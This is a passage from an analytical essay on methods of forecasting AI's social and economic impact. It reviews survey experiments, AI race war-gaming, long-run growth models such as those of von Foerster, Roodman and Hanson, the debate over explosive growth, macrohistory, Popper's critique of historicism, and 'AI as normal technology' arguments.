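A later study, the Moral Machine, showed people pictures of two possible accidents and asked which they preferred. It collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world and found differences between cultures. Each picture combined several features, so if someone spares two children crossing legally instead of three adults crossing illegally, we can't tell from that choice alone whether age or the law mattered more. But researchers can estimate the effect of each feature by varying them separately over many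 pairs.

Comparing groups can also give an accurate estimate of a rule's effect when people overstate what they will buy, as they often do, provided that both groups exaggerate by the same amount. Suppose 60 percent of participants say they would buy an unregulated car and 35 percent say they would buy a regulated one, but the true figures are 40 and 15 percent. The regulation reduces sales by 25 percentage points in either case.

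Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Participants may not know how they would react, because people predict their own feelings badly even in familiar situations. Some participants will fill any gaps in the description with science fiction they know. The real technology may also differ from the imagined one. About twenty years ago, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to improve human thinking, but the field developed in other directions. Society may also change in the meantime, as it did when COVID-19 made people more willing to accept care robots.

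Self-driving cars are a good example of a technology arriving in an unexpected form. By 2024 Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco, but when Rahwan and colleagues wrote, nobody could buy a fully autonomous car. Someone who takes a ten-minute taxi ride doesn't make the buying decision that the experiments studied. The conflict between citizens and customers may still exist, but we can't tell from answers about buying a car how strongly it affects people who hire one.

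To help participants react realistically, experimenters can replace written descriptions with pictures, mock apps, virtual reality or a staged situation. In one study, people took instructions from a robot boss and tended to obey it. The robot blinked and moved its neck automatically, but experimenters watching through cameras secretly controlled its decisions. Researchers have also built whole habitats, at greater expense, to simulate missions to Mars. But a convincing simulation may lead participants to act out the future that the experimenters have in mind.

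No simulation can fix a wrong guess about the technology or about society. To reduce this risk, Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that already exist at least as small prototypes, would have effects quickly, and would change society only moderately. For example, researchers could ask which traits parents would select in an embryo, but could hardly measure how people would treat children without those traits generations later. For AI, Rahwan and colleagues suggest studying narrower applications, such as automated medical triage.

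These rules make the results more trustworthy, but they also exclude most of what Good, Vinge and *AI 2027* describe. Researchers can't put a participant in a room with a superintelligence, and a person playing one has only human intelligence.

Experiments that began about a decade ago offer the best chance to check the method on AI. In them, people played cooperation games with software agents. In a typical game, both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. People cooperated less with cooperative machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Companies now use AI agents widely, and Rahwan and colleagues say this research gave society "a head start". They don't name a decision about agents that it improved or compare its results with how people treat agents today, though researchers could now make that comparison.

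Rahwan and colleagues have more evidence of influence for cars, where they say the studies informed policy recommendations and later legislation. They admit that such influence is hard to trace because companies and some policymakers don't say how they use research. Evidence of influence also doesn't show that the resulting laws were better.

### Playing the states and companies

When one author writes a scenario, the same person decides what a company does and how its rivals respond. In a role-playing game, somebody else plays the rival and is trying to win, which is a good reason to think that players will find moves a lone writer would miss.

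*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, the game that grew out of Avin's survey of methods. Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and divides its researchers among AI projects. Teams make these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its political, military and cyber strength.

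The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Once a team builds it, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

The facilitators noticed that teams very often stole one another's models or research secrets. They also saw companies tell governments how much they cared about safety and then often neglect it. In one example, a company signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is finished, but continues in secret. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, and agreements they made under time pressure usually failed. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, preferably after years of building trust and with strict compliance checks. The facilitators say that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI.

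Some of these patterns come partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and then observed that governments usually fell behind. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They compared their impressions in a discussion led by a fourth author, who hadn't run any games, but they had filled in the standard report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations.

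The players were unusually well informed, since at least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to. This makes the moves more realistic technically, but not necessarily politically. Even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members often already worry about AI, so those players may have been more willing than real leaders to give up an advantage for safety.

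The paper therefore records only what the facilitators learned. A separate evaluation of the game's effect on participants had not yet been published when the paper appeared. The paper also does not test whether players later made better decisions, or whether the patterns in the games match later events.

The facilitators could have tested how much the rules matter, because in 2023 they introduced a version of the game with a set of policies for governing advanced AI, but they left those games out of the study. If governments kept up much better in that version, their slowness in the other games might come from players not knowing what to try rather than from the speed of AI. A proper test would assign groups to the two versions at random, because groups that played after ChatGPT came out probably already knew more about AI.

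## Does long-run economic history point to explosive growth?

Researchers can fit a curve to thousands of years of population or output and extrapolate it, though they can't put a whole economy into an experiment or a role-playing game. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the most notorious example, a formula for world population that becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. For early October 2026, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

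### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that came closest to them:

people = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. The formula was typically within about 7 percent of the estimates, which is impressive for a curve with three adjustable numbers. It is much less accurate for the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

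They chose this shape because people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster still. Most other animals multiply more slowly when they are crowded, because they compete for food. The exact date was partly a joke. David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that they chose a Friday the 13th.

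Here is how the formula has done, using the middle of each year:

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 15.5% |

For more than thirty years the real population was above the formula's prediction. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms says in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to doomsday. On current estimates the two were about equal by then, and the formula's predictions have been far too high since.

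But the trend had broken much earlier. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. By the mid-1970s it was slower than the formula required, and for almost twenty years after that the population stayed above the predicted level only because earlier growth had been faster than predicted. The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether a growth law still holds than the total, which can appear to fit the law for decades after it has failed.

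The law failed because people had fewer children. The worldwide average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. Birth rates fell earliest in rich countries, where food was most plentiful, so the formula's lack of any limit on resources can't be the main reason it failed, although *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the formula, says it is. The post also points out that a curve with doomsday around 2100 fits the population figures reasonably well. Von Foerster and his colleagues had given a margin of only five and a half years either way, which assumed that the formula was right.

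### Why the curve reaches infinity

A more general version of the formula can describe output as well as population. If y is the size of the economy,

dy/dt = a × y^(1+B).

Here dy/dt is how fast y is rising, and a and B are constants that economists estimate from the data. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = a × y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above 0, growth is superexponential, because a bigger economy grows by a larger percentage. With B = 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. (Von Foerster's formula has a B of about 1.01.)

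Whenever B is above 0, y becomes infinite after

1 ÷ (B × g) years,

where g is today's growth rate. This is because y^(−B) falls by the same amount, a × B, every year. A quantity that falls steadily reaches zero at a definite time, and when y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year and B is 0.55, it takes 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. If B is 1, it takes about 33. As in the timelines model for *AI 2027*, the doublings keep getting shorter. In the 61-year case the first takes about 19 years, and each later one takes about a third less time than the one before.

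A finite world can't produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation must fail at some point, but it can describe a great deal of growth before then. In the 61-year case, with six years to go, the economy is growing by 30 percent a year and is already about 66 times its present size. It stays below a million times its present size until the last 11 days. So someone could reject the final years and still expect extraordinary growth before them. But the equation could also fail much sooner, as it did for population in 1968, and we can't predict when from the mathematics.

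Roodman suggests reading a prediction of infinite output either as a sign that output could grow enormously, though not infinitely, or as a warning that fast growth could destroy something it depends on and cause a collapse. In his more complicated models, where growth can use up natural resources, output never becomes infinite, but explosive growth can turn into collapse. His conclusion that the world economy is probably less stable over the long term than two centuries of steady growth suggest is a much weaker claim than a date for infinite output, and more believable.

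### More people, more ideas

In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer offered the best-known explanation of why growth should speed up. Unlike most goods, such as grain, the same idea can be used by everyone. A larger population has more people who might think of a better plough, and every farmer can use the design once one of them does. Before modern times, most of the extra food from such improvements fed extra people instead of making everyone richer, and those people had more ideas in turn.

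Suppose a million people come up with one useful idea per century, and each idea lets the land feed 1 percent more people. A population of one million then grows by about 1 percent per century, and a population of ten million by about 10 percent. The growth rate is proportional to the population, so B = 1. If good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, B is lower. Kremer estimated B at 1.22 from population figures up to 1960, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

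World output shows a similar pattern. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next ones, up to 1975, took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the one in progress when he wrote was taking even longer. Growth therefore accelerated over the long run, but the most recent data, which are also the most reliable, don't show acceleration.

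Roodman built a more rigorous statistical model of this kind of growth. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated deviations from it as errors. In his model, chance affects growth at every moment, and its effects carry forward. An epidemic that kills many people also delays the ideas they would have had, so it might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories and a probability for each. Roodman fitted it to estimates of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The fit gave a B of 0.55 and a median date of 2047 for infinite output.

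He also calculated that the chance of no explosion ever happening was about one in 10^69, a figure that makes sense only if the model is certainly right. Even a 5 percent chance that the equation has the wrong form matters far more than anything the equation gives.

The date is also earlier than today's growth rate would suggest. By the formula above, reaching infinity 28 years after 2019 with a B of 0.55 would require growth of about 6.5 percent a year, roughly twice the actual rate. The model bases its growth predictions mainly on the size of the economy, and it predicts faster growth than we see for an economy as large as ours. Roodman accepts that his projection conflicts with the laws of physics and the steady growth of recent times.

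He answers that the steady growth itself needs explaining. Output per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, while population growth has fallen to about a quarter of its earlier rate. Standard models produce steady growth only if the economist assumes that something outside the model, such as technology, grows steadily. If every input depends on output, growth almost always speeds up or dies away. He therefore thinks we can't rule out that two centuries of steady growth are a temporary departure from a longer trend.

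This is a fair reason for doubt, but the departure could also be towards slower growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested whether productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, grows by a constant percentage or by a constant amount. They found strong evidence for a constant amount across countries and periods. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent by the time productivity reaches 200. In the equation above, B for productivity would be −1. This is evidence against any built-in tendency to accelerate in modern economies, though it doesn't show what would happen if machines did the research.

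### A few jumps instead of a curve

Robin Hanson, the author of *The Age of Em*, had proposed a different pattern in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000). He thinks the economy has had a few separate modes of growth, each with a constant doubling time. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, keeps growing at its own faster rate, and eventually dominates. His preferred version has three modes:

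| Mode | Doubling time | When it came to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model fitted the data with an average error of 1.7 percent, while the best curve of von Foerster's type had an average error of 10 percent and became infinite in 2004. Hanson's model should fit better because it has more adjustable numbers, but the difference is large.

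He then asked what a fourth mode would be like. If it sped up growth by as much as the earlier transitions did, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. This estimate is very fragile. In another version of the model, which adds four modes together, the same reasoning gives a doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. Between the May and December versions of the paper, Hanson changed the next doubling time in his summary from weeks to days. He had only three or four past transitions, too few for any statistical method to give a precise answer.

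We can now check part of Hanson's model. In 2020, when industry was supposed to overtake farming, his equation gives growth of around 5.5 percent a year, about halfway between the rates of the two modes. Actual growth was about 3 to 4 percent a year in the decade before the pandemic. Output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Both Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve predicted faster growth than we have had.

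The most thorough criticism of the curve is *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), by the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel. He agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump from slow to fast growth explains the data at least as well.

Much of his case is about the quality of the early figures. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Using only the figures up to 1700, he found that B could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes ordinary exponential growth. He also looked at radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists use to estimate a region's past population. These often show a burst of growth around the time farming became intensive there, which looks more like a sudden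 jump than a gradual acceleration.

Roodman's own results contain another hint that the early figures are unreliable. If a model is well calibrated, about a fifth of the real figures should fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. In Roodman's model most of them do, so recorded history is smoother than the model implies. This may be because historians often fill gaps in the record with smooth guesses. If so, a curve that fits those figures is weak evidence about how economies actually grew.

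In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Christiano showed that one plausible correction to the estimated size of the economy in the year 0 removes most of the evidence that growth accelerated before 1500. The usual population estimates, about 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 170 million in the year 0, imply about 40-fold growth over that period. Suppose the economy then grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before the year 0. That is far more than 40-fold, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the figure for the year 0 is too low, and the economy only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold, which is much closer to the population estimates.

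Christiano accepted that the ancient figures were too poor to decide the question, but he still preferred the curve because it has fewer adjustable parts than a series of jumps and because three exponential modes fit the figures since 1500 badly. Garfinkel replied that the Industrial Revolution took a few centuries, so nobody should expect clean exponential growth during it. He also gave more weight to historians, who usually explain the change by factors such as coal, high wages, trade and new institutions. These factors seemed to him too important to treat as noise around a curve that depends on population alone.

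Garfinkel's argument is stronger against Kremer's theory than against the possibility of explosive growth. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, although any B above 0 eventually leads to infinity. Garfinkel agreed that the criticism was valid. Roodman also pointed out that a series of jumps can reach infinity, just as a curve can, if each jump is larger and comes sooner than the one before.

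By the end, their views about the future were surprisingly close. Garfinkel thought that if growth had jumped twice, a neutral observer should put the chance of at least one more jump, at some point, above 50 percent. Christiano's reading of history was "maybe, maybe not". Roodman gave significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more jumps.

For a forecast up to 2100, the reference class matters more than whether we model growth as a curve or as a series of jumps. If we count years, there have been two jumps in about 12,000 years, which gives roughly a 1 percent chance of another in the next 74. If we count doublings of output, as Hanson does, a jump has come after about eight of them. At 3 percent growth, output will double about three more times by 2100. If each doubling has a one-in-eight chance of bringing a jump, the total chance is about a third. Counting doublings makes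 more sense if growth itself causes the jumps, for example by producing new ideas. But that theory is what's in dispute, and two jumps are too few to test it.

### Can machines replace the missing people?

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then Roodman's colleague, calls growth explosive if GWP rises by more than 30 percent a year, which would double it in less than three years. He argues that AI could repair a broken link in the old feedback loop, in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory predicts. The rest of the world followed later, which is why von Foerster's formula held until 1968.

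If AI systems could do most human work, including research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. This would bring back the loop, and new AI systems wouldn't take twenty years to become productive, as people do. Good's intelligence explosion is a similar loop, but it takes place among the machines and doesn't need a growing economy.

The loop has to be strong enough, and a simplified version of Roodman's equations shows how strong. Growth keeps accelerating if

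R + 1 ÷ (1 − φ) > 1.

R is the share of production from inputs that output can buy more of. The number φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Roodman estimates φ at roughly −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015. At −3, doubling the level of technology makes each dollar of research only an eighth as productive, and the second term is 0.25.

In Roodman's illustrative figures, people and their skills account for 0.6 of production, capital such as machines and buildings for 0.3, and natural resources for 0.1. When more output meant more people, R was 0.9 and the total was 1.15, so growth accelerated even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Once population stops responding to output, R falls to 0.3 and the total to 0.55, which is too low for growth to accelerate. If AI takes over some human work, that share counts towards R again. With φ at −3, AI would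 have to take over more than 75 percent of human work to raise the total above 1.

But Roodman also uses a φ of −0.5 as an example, following another economist's simulation. The second term is then 0.67, and AI would need to take over only about 6 percent of human work, rather than most of it. The result therefore depends heavily on φ, which economists find very hard to measure.

Growth can also take a long time to become explosive after the total crosses the threshold. With φ at −3 and every job automated, the total is only 1.15. That is so close to the threshold that output, starting from 3 percent growth, would take more than 200 years to reach infinity. Explosive growth by 2100 would therefore require something else, such as a large jump in the growth rate when machines first replace workers.

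Economists distrust "knife-edge" assumptions, which give the claimed result only if some number has exactly the right value. Steady growth is the knife-edge case in this equation, because it requires a total of exactly 1 if output can buy every important input. That supports Roodman's view that steady growth is the harder thing to explain. But most economists avoid the problem by assuming that population doesn't depend on output, which has described rich countries well for over a century. The argument for explosive growth depends on AI making that assumption false.

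Davidson has a second argument that doesn't depend on ideas at all. Today, a factory that keeps buying machines soon has nobody left to run them, so each new machine adds less than the one before. If machines could also run the machines, this wouldn't happen, and capital could build more capital at a constant rate:

growth = share of output reinvested ÷ (capital ÷ yearly output) − wear.

Suppose the world reinvests a quarter of its output, its capital is worth three years of output, and 5 percent of that capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25 ÷ 3 − 0.05, or about 3 percent. For growth to reach 30 percent at the same rate of reinvestment, the world's capital would have to be worth only eight or nine months of output. If people reinvested half of what they produced, the capital could be worth about 17 months of output. So even complete automation isn't enough if robots, chips and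 power stations are expensive compared with what they produce in a year. An argument for explosive growth by this route therefore needs an estimate of how quickly the machines will pay for themselves.

### Bottlenecks and other objections

One objection is that growth of 30 percent a year is far outside anything on record. Davidson replies that 3 percent was once unprecedented too. On Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The reply shows that growth can exceed all past rates, but the first two dates rest on the figures that Garfinkel distrusts, and growth has stayed near 3 percent for more than a century.

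In the most comprehensive survey of economists' expectations that Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average up to 2100. This is evidence against explosive growth, though perhaps not strong evidence. The survey gave the experts growth rates only for the twentieth century and no information about AI, so their answers show what economists expect if the future is like the recent past. On average, they also rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

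The objection about bottlenecks is more serious. Even if AI does nearly all the work, a few necessary tasks that still need people could hold back the whole economy. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei made a similar point about experiments that take time however clever the scientist is. How much bottlenecks limit growth depends on how easily people can do without the tasks that AI doesn't do.

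Suppose 10 percent of today's work will always need people. In the worst case, every product needs some of that work in a fixed proportion. If everyone moves into those jobs, output can grow tenfold and then has to stop growing. At 30 percent a year, that takes almost nine years. If half of all work needs people, output can only double, which takes less than three years. A bottleneck therefore rules out endless explosive growth, but it may still allow a burst that would transform the world. In practice the burst would be slower, because people can't all change jobs at once.

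In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and thought most were unlikely to settle the question. They still advised against high confidence that AI would cause explosive growth. They were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI and how far physical bottlenecks would slow production, and long-run growth data can't help with either.

Davidson reached a similar conclusion, that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He thinks stagnation is highly plausible too. Over the past 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially, but the growth rate of output per person has stayed about the same because ideas have become harder to find. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly. Unless machines compensate, growth in output per person should then fall.

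The economy as a whole also shows no sign yet of explosive growth. In a scenario Christiano has described for how it might first appear, an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two while it is still too small to affect the total. By the time it makes up 10 percent of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. Governments that watched only total growth would therefore get very little warning, but they could notice much sooner by measuring the automated part separately.

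## What can grand patterns and historical analogies say about AI?

Even with a correct growth curve, we wouldn't know who will govern a richer world or who will do well in it. Some macrohistorians have instead looked for patterns in who governs and who does well. Other writers compare AI with one or two past technologies, which takes less theory.

### Cycles and stages

In 1377, the North African judge and historian Ibn Khaldun described a cycle in which dynasties rise and fall. A desert tribe's members need one another to survive, so they are strongly loyal to the group. This loyalty helps them conquer a rich city whose rulers have gone soft. The conquerors' children get used to comfort, their grandchildren have to hire others to fight for them, and soon a tougher tribe takes over. Ibn Khaldun estimated that a dynasty lasts about three generations of 40 years each.

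Karl Marx thought history moved in one direction, through stages. In his theory, new ways of producing things outgrow the old rules about ownership, so feudalism gives way to capitalism and capitalism to socialism. He mostly expected the change to socialism to start in the most industrial countries, but the first lasting revolution in his name came in Russia, where most people were peasants.

Johan Galtung and Sohail Inayatullah compare about twenty such thinkers in *Macrohistory and Macrohistorians* (1997). In futures work, Inayatullah uses these theories largely to expose people's assumptions about how change happens. For example, if a group planning for AI assumes steady progress, he might ask what a cyclical theorist would expect.

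Applying theories of macrohistory to AI can raise good questions. Ibn Khaldun's cycle works only because rulers need loyal soldiers, so a dynasty with an army of obedient machines might escape it and last much longer than the 120 years he considered typical. But there are twenty theories to choose from, so one of them will fit almost any future.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought the whole search for laws of history was a mistake, which he called historicism. He put his main argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

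1. What people know strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The second step is right about what a discovery will contain, but we can sometimes predict how fast a field will move without knowing what it will find. In 2015 nobody could have described the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. But people could have extended the trend in the computing power used to train AI, which did continue.

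Popper accepted that trends exist but objected to treating them as laws, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Von Foerster's population curve, for example, failed because people began having fewer children. A forecaster who extends a trend in AI should therefore say what conditions keep it going, such as money for new chip factories, and what would show that those conditions were ending.

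In a 2017 blog post, *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone applies Karl Popper's critique of historicism to Ray Kurzweil and other futurists. Perone objects to people presenting predictions as science, not to the predictions themselves. The criticism is fair to Kurzweil, whose forecast of life expectancy failed because he ignored what was driving the trend, but less fair to forecasters who publish their assumptions and give probabilities.

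The argument is strongest against detailed forecasts of what happens after AI systems start making most discoveries, and it barely weakens a forecast that AI systems will handle longer coding tasks next year.

### Turchin's forecast of unrest

Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, has tried to turn macrohistory into a mathematical science. In 2010 he forecast in *Nature* that instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade.

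The theory behind the forecast comes from the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who compared revolutions to earthquakes. Nobody can predict the trigger, but researchers can measure the pressure. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the formula as

political stress = popular distress × elite competition × state weakness.

They calculate the three parts like this:

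- **Popular distress** is the share of people living in cities, times the share aged 20 to 29, divided by the relative wage. The relative wage is a worker's wage divided by output per person.
- **Elite competition** is the number of elite people for each government job, divided by the elite's relative income.
- **State weakness** is the national debt as a share of output, times the share of people who distrust the government.

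The second part is the most original. When wages lag behind output, more of the surplus goes to those at the top and more people become rich. But the number of powerful positions doesn't grow as fast, so a growing number of ambitious people are disappointed, and some turn against the system.

Because the parts multiply, the index doubles if each one rises by only 26 percent. For the same reason, a country with no national debt would score zero, however poor and angry its people were, so the formula can't be quite right.

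Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev counted anti-government demonstrations and riots up to 2018. In the United States both became about ten times as frequent after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. They concluded that the forecast was accurate. But the unrest was milder than in the 1960s, when riots outnumbered peaceful demonstrations. After 2010 there were about five demonstrations for every riot.

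The obvious objection is that the forecast was fairly safe, because unrest was very low in 2010 and had more room to rise than to fall. Suppose someone without the theory would have put the chance of a rise at 60 percent, and someone who accepted it would have said 90 percent. After seeing the rise, a reader who had thought the theory 20 percent likely to be true should move only to about 27 percent. Predicting a tenfold rise would have been much bolder, but Turchin didn't say how large the rise would be. In his favour, he published the forecast in advance, and some well-informed people expected the opposite. Turchin and Korotayev point to the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose 2011 book argued that violence was declining.

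Other details weaken the result. The counts were checked against a second database only up to 2010, when the forecast period begins. The detailed British model came out in 2017, when most of the decade was over. Unrest also rose around the same time in France, Italy and Spain, although the five countries' earlier peaks had come at different times. This suggests a shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, but the index leaves out influences from abroad.

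Besides this one forecast, Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty historical cases that researchers have studied with the theory. Nearly all of them are crises, however, so we can't use the list to estimate how often stress builds up without leading to a crisis.

Time magazine gave more prominence to a simpler pattern, in which American turmoil peaks about every 50 years. Turchin and Korotayev left this cycle out of the model and warn against forecasting by counting the years since the last outbreak. The cycle has only three peaks, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and the one due in 1820 never came.

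### Steam, electricity and "normal technology"

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to many further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and its benefits were slow to arrive. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly twenty years after Edison's first power stations. Their share reached half roughly two decades later.

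Steam-powered factories had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with a big electric motor, which didn't help much. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building and new habits, and productivity growth in American manufacturing picked up sharply only after the First World War.

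Steam power was also slow to bring economic gains. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830. At first, the industries that used steam were too small to affect the whole economy much. If an industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy becomes 10 percent more productive in a year, the whole economy gains only 0.2 percent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reason from this history in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They think AI will transform the economy, but over decades. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the route into four stages:

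1. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model.
2. Companies turn it into products.
3. People start using the products and learn what they are good for.
4. Organisations, laws and customs change to fit.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mostly speeds up only the first, so the two authors' view doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about that view. They also accept a limit much like Popper's on what can be foreseen. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but not about computers.

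In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They report that almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason for longer before answering, fewer than 1 percent used one on any given day. They take this as a sign that people adopt new abilities slowly. But they also say that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This means the barrier was partly an awkward menu, which companies can fix quickly.

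A deeper objection, made by oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that slow effects don't imply that AI is like earlier technologies. This is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor need only the weaker claim that institutions will be slow to adopt AI. If hospitals take ten years to change their procedures, they may take ten years with AI as well, however strange AI is. Their argument then depends on whether AI still has to be adopted by existing organisations to have an effect. A company with no human staff could compete with old firms without waiting for them to reorganise, though it would still need customers, permits and buildings.

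The two authors expect outside obstacles of this kind to remain even if AI systems learn to improve themselves. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that self-improvement would make this more likely.

### The Industrial Revolution and the wage lag

*AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI's impact over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution (quoted in irvingwb, 2025). *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that even the Industrial Revolution may be too small a comparison. When machines replaced physical labor, people moved to mental work, but it isn't clear what they would move to if machines took over that work too.

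That is a good reason to expect a large effect, but the Industrial Revolution is poor evidence for a fast one. If Crafts is right, James Watt's steam engine had barely changed Britain's productivity by 1800, a generation after it was introduced. A forecaster who expects AI to bring more change than the Industrial Revolution within ten years needs another reason to expect it so soon, such as the argument that AI will speed up its own development.

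The comparison is more useful for thinking about who gains. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose about 46 percent while real wages rose only 12 percent. The economic historian Robert Allen named this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about it at the time. Wages grew faster than output per worker over the following sixty years, but by then someone who started work in 1790 would have been old or dead.

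In Turchin's terms, the relative wage fell by roughly a quarter, which would raise his measure of popular distress by about 30 percent if nothing else changed. Britain had riots and then a mass movement for the vote, but no revolution. So a wage lag this long doesn't have to end in collapse, though one that developed faster might leave governments less time to respond.

Engels' pause came up again in February 2026, after a widely read scenario described AI destroying office jobs and crashing the economy by 2028. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the trading firm's reply that higher productivity lowers prices and raises real incomes, as it has since the steam engine. This is true of total income, but Engels' pause shows that wages can rise much less than total income for decades. That would be far less severe than a crash but still bad for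 most people.

Allen told a journalist that Britain and America have been in a new pause since the early 1970s. If he's right, AI can't have started it, and anyone who blames AI for today's weak wages has to separate its effect from a fifty-year-old trend.

### How often does technology jump?

Steam and electricity arrived gradually, but two examples are too few to show how common sudden jumps are. The research group AI Impacts looked for them in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone reached 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early.

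A jump counted as large if it was at least 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and as robust if that trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it. The group found ten events that caused large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends had at least one. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive.

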